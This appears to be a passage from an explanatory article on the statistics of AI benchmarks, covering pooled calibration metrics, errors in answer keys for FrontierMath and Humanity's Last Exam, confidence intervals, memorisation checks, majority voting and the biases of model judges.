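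Discarding questions that models answered correctly also makes models look overconfident. Phan and colleagues found calibration errors above 70 percentage points for every model they tested. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, and 80 are right. If the organisers discard the questions it answered correctly, its confidence on the remaining 20 is still 80%, but its accuracy is 0%. The full effect applies only to the models used to filter the questions, but it partly applies to other models because they share many of the same mistakes. A large calibration error on this exam is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence on ordinary questions.

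Finally, getting 90% of words right is very different from getting 90% of claims or programs right. If a transcript has 95% of its words right and the errors are independent, only about 36% of its 20-word sentences are free of errors ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, has 100 tasks with 1,275 criteria in total, and a model passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently, would pass roughly a quarter of the tasks.

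### How pooling misleads

Suppose a model gives 100 answers on each of two tasks. On task A, every answer has 90% confidence and 90 are right. On task B, every answer has 50% confidence and 50 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated on both tasks, but its confidence never varies within a task, so its AUROC on each is 0.5.

If we put the 200 answers together, there are 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs:

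| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | Task B | 90 × 50 = 4,500 | 1 |
| Task A | Task A | 90 × 10 = 900 | ½ |
| Task B | Task B | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | ½ |
| Task B | Task A | 50 × 10 = 500 | 0 |

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{4{,}500 + \tfrac{1}{2}(900 + 2{,}500)}{8{,}400} \approx 0.74$$

The pooled figure of 0.74 is calculated correctly, and someone who has to check answers from both tasks should start with task B. But the figure is misleading for anyone who uses the model only for task A, because the model's confidence would not help them.

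Pooling inflates the Brier score's verdict in the same way. A useful reference point is a constant guess that attaches the model's overall accuracy $a$ to every answer, which has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. The improvement over it is

$$\text{Brier skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{a(1-a)}$$

A skill of 0 means the confidence is no better than the constant guess, and a negative skill means it is worse. In the example, the skill is 0 on each task. In the pooled answers, accuracy is 70%, so the constant guess has a Brier score of 0.21, while the model's is 0.17. Pooling therefore raises the skill to 0.19, although the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones within a task.

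Pooling can also hide miscalibration, just as merging groups can for ECE, because overconfidence on one task can cancel out underconfidence on another.

The constant guess also helps to interpret corrected confidence. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness, and counted a rating as correct if it was close enough to the human one. They then adjusted the models' confidence with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to graded answers. For the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this reduced the calibration error from 0.441 to 0.033 and the Brier score from 0.420 to 0.215.

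Wang and colleagues found that the corrected confidences often bunched near the overall accuracy, so a constant guess would have achieved similar improvements, even though both look large. To tell whether the corrected confidence is still useful, a reader would need to compare its Brier score of 0.215 with that of a constant guess on the same answers.

Even a simple average of accuracies depends on a choice of weights. In its overall index, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 factual questions, and FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 coding tasks, a weight of 15% each. If it gave every item equal weight instead, AA-Omniscience would count about 23 times as much as FrontierCode 2.0.

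### When the reference answer is wrong

Suppose that a model answers 95% of open-ended questions correctly, but 5% of the reference answers are wrong. If the errors in the key are unrelated to the model's own errors, the model gets credit for 95% of the 95% of questions with a sound reference answer, or about 90%. In general,

$$\text{score} = a(1-e) + me$$

where $a$ is the model's true accuracy, $e$ is the share of wrong reference answers, and $m$ is the chance that the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. For open-ended questions, $m$ is usually close to zero. It can be much higher if the key contains a popular misconception, or if a similar model wrote the key. The score can then be too high rather than too low.

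Errors in the key matter most for the best models. In this example, the recorded error rate is 9.75%, and almost half of that (4.75 points) comes from correct answers that the key marks as wrong. A second model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 85.5%. It makes twice as many mistakes as the first model, but its recorded error rate of 14.5% is only about one and a half times as high.

Confidence suffers too. If the first model correctly gives its answers 95% confidence, it will appear overconfident by about five points.

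### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems written by experts, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set.

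The earlier reviews had missed most of these errors. Expert mathematicians had checked each problem, and Epoch AI reported at the time that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in only about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI later used AI systems to help review the problems. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it estimated that about a third had fatal errors, though people had not finished checking. The estimated error rate of an answer key therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the key has been reviewed.

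If every faulty problem had made a correct solution fail, no model could have legitimately scored above 58% on the old version. On the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose but the ranking of the models remained similar.

The research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check the answer in full.

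Rejecting questions that models got right would have made this worse. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes hardly any of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong reference answer. The share of questions with wrong reference answers therefore rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240).

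In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, and many uncertain questions may be fine, so the 73% of questions in these two groups is not the share of reference answers that were wrong.

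They then tested the models on the text-only questions. "Revised questions" here are those whose wording or answer changed:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected | Calibration error on revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
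| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

The gain on all questions was roughly a quarter of the gain on the revised questions, so about a quarter of the text questions probably had a changed problem or answer. The ranking of these five models on the full set did not change, as with FrontierMath.

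On the revised questions, more than half of the apparent miscalibration of GPT-5.2 disappeared. The model had often been confident and right when the key was wrong. (The measure is a variant of calibration error that gives large gaps more weight, so the figures aren't comparable with the ECEs of other tests.)

All five models also did better on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole. This could be because the filter kept easy questions whenever their reference answers were wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers as evidence when deciding what to revise. Reviewers who focus on questions where models disagree with the key will rarely find a mistake that the models and the key share, so the corrected scores may be slightly too high.

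### Small tests and memorised questions

Even with a perfect key, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent questions, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68% on the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, or 36 of the 41 that Epoch AI keeps private. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for so few problems, gives a range of 74% to 95% for that score.

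Artificial Analysis runs each of FrontierCode's 132 tasks three times. This evens out luck in the model's attempts but not in which tasks were chosen, because the repeats add no new tasks. For a score of 45.5%, the margin of error could be as large as 8.5 points, well above Claude Opus 5.5's 2.7-point lead over GPT-6 Astra.

Two models that attempt the same questions are better compared using only the questions on which their results differ. For example, model X might solve five more tasks than model Y. If X alone solved 15 and Y alone solved 10, the difference could easily be luck, since 25 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 42% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation if X alone solved five and Y alone solved none, since five tosses all land on the same side only 6% of the time.

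Errors on the words in a transcript aren't independent, because one poor recording can cause hundreds of them. A confidence interval for a word error rate should therefore treat each recording or page, rather than each word, as one sample.

Models may also have seen the questions during training. Benchmark developers can test for this by publishing some questions, keeping others private and comparing the scores. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis reports that the public and private net scores of 86 models had a correlation of 0.991, and that public scores were 0.2 points lower on average.

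Both figures are necessary, because the correlation could be close to 1 even if every model had scored ten points higher on the public questions, and the average difference could be close to zero if a few models had memorised the public questions and the rest had done slightly worse on them. Together, the two figures make widespread memorisation unlikely, although a single model could still have memorised the questions.

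However, Artificial Analysis took these measurements when it launched the new version, which excludes the 600 questions published earlier. If the current public questions first appeared at the launch, no model could have learned them from the published set. The result would then show that the two sets are equally difficult, a precondition for treating a gap in later scores as evidence of memorisation.

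Keeping questions private doesn't always keep them from developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses.

### Can agreement replace an answer key?

Without an answer key, one could ask many models, or one model many times, and accept the most common answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this with five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. They refer to five benchmarks in their abstract but describe four: the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 questions each on facts (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense) and events that happened after the models were trained. Each question had two possible answers.

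The researchers drew 25 answers to each question from each model. Besides a simple majority vote, they tried four other rules, such as giving confident answers more weight. At up to 25 times the computation of a single answer, no rule consistently improved accuracy. These are some results for the majority vote:

| Model | BoolQ, single answer | BoolQ, majority of 25 | Com2Sense, single answer | Com2Sense, majority of 25 |
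|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 62.5% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 51.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 77.1% |

The small gains on BoolQ are within the margin of error for 100 questions. The large losses on Com2Sense are harder to explain. GPT-OSS-20B's figures are consistent only if at least 39% of its answers were right on the questions where the majority answer was wrong. The results of such close votes should often change between runs, but raising the temperature rarely changed the majority answer. The losses may therefore have another cause, such as a difference between the prompts.

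Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame shared errors for the lack of improvement, and they have good evidence that models share them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, when several models were wrong about the same problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet the choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35, so shared knowledge can't be the only reason models agree.

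They also argue that voting works best on two-option questions, which seems wrong. As in the bridge example, a right answer with only 40% of the votes can win if the wrong votes are scattered across several answers. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, so a right answer with 40% loses. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust voting on yes-or-no questions, but it is weaker evidence about open ones.

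Agreement can still help someone decide what to check. When GPT-5 answered each SimpleQA question twice, withholding inconsistent answers removed about two thirds of its errors. The lay summary of the study's conference version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, recommends using agreement only as a signal for further checks.

A cleverer rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and people predict, on average, that 92% will think so. The correct answer, "no", gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule picks it. The rule only works if a minority know the truth and also know that most people don't. The models showed no consistent sign of such a minority. Reversing the rule gave 80% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, but its questions were chosen because models get them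 wrong, so almost any method that reverses the models' usual answer would do well on them.

Experts can grade answers without a key, but this can take a long time. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs written by AI. Grading a single proof typically takes half a year or more. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

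### How far to trust a model judge

A language model that grades answers can make two kinds of mistake, and their effect depends on the model under test. Suppose that a judge accepts 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a score of

$$0.90 \times 0.98 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.892$$

which is nearly correct. A model that is right 40% of the time gets 45.2%, about five points too many. A judge that agrees closely with people on a strong model's answers may therefore be too generous to a weak one.

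A judge may also favour answers from its own family of models. If it accepted 20% of that family's wrong answers instead of 10%, a model from the family with 40% accuracy would score 51.2%, six points more than an equally accurate model from another family. On competition mathematics, changing the judge has changed both the scores and the ranking of the models.

On SimpleQA, the judge and human readers disagreed on only 2 of 300 short answers, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 2.4%. A judge with that rate can separate models whose scores are ten points apart, but not one point apart.

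Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from different developers to reduce favouritism in some tests, including AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. One judge decides each check, and it is the same judge for every model tested. This should spread any favouritism more evenly, though the company gives no measurement of how well it works. A panel also can't remove mistakes that all three judges share.

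The judge's instructions limit what a score can measure. In AA-Briefcase, the judge is given the finished work but not the source files it cites. The judge is told to assess whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, not whether the source supports the claim, so work with plausible but false citations could pass. By contrast, Artificial Analysis has work checked against the source documents in its version of a legal test by the company Harvey, and gives no credit for work found to contain a material hallucination.

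Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a judge's own confidence may be miscalibrated, which would bias rankings that rely on it. One remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the same answers. Suppose the judge accepts 88% of 5,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it accepts 87% and people accept 84%. Subtracting that 3-point difference gives a better estimate of 85% for the full set. The sample has a margin of error, but it shows whether the judge is systematically generous.

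### A common report for every task

Five entries would make results from different tasks easier to compare:

- accuracy, with its baseline and a 95% interval
- Brier skill, the improvement over a constant guess
- AUROC within the task
- the error rate when the system answers only the 80% of items about which it is most confident
- the estimated share of wrong reference answers or faulty tests

The fixed share of 80% matters because models differ in how often they decline to answer. Without it, a model that declines more often can have a lower error rate than another model even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

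The table fills in the report for three results from this field. An asterisk marks figures calculated from published ones, and "none" means no published figure seems to exist.

| Entry | Facts: Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience 1.1 | Code: best result on SWE-bench Pro | Transcription: Qwen 3.6 on the Uruguayan archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | A question | A fix that passes all tests | A word |
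| Result | 68% correct | 80.3% solved | 5.0% word error rate on the median page |
| 95% interval | ±1.7 points* | ±2.9 points* | None |
| Baseline | Near 0% for a blind guess | Near 0% for unchanged code | 25.2% word error rate for docTR, a traditional program |
| Brier score of a constant guess | 0.218* | 0.158* | None |
| Brier skill | None | None | None |
| AUROC within the task | None | None | None |
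| Error rate with 80% answered | None (about 24%* with the 90% it chose to answer) | None | None |
| Estimated key error | None | About 30% of tasks | None |

In the code column, the margin of 2.9 points covers only chance variation in the choice of tasks. About 30% of the tasks are broken, so the share of problems the model can really solve could differ from 80.3% by far more than 2.9 points.

Most of the missing entries concern confidence, and developers could fill them in without writing new tests, since the grades already exist. For the factual questions, the model could state a percentage with each answer. Before the hidden tests run, a coding agent could estimate the chance that its patch will pass. Transcription systems already calculate a probability for every token, and a tester could combine these into a confidence for each word.

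Estimating the error rate of an answer key takes more work, because someone has to check the reference answers. If experts checked 200 randomly chosen answers and found 10 wrong, the estimate would be 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 9%. The interval is valid only if the experts find every error in their sample, and the early reviewers of FrontierMath evidently missed some.
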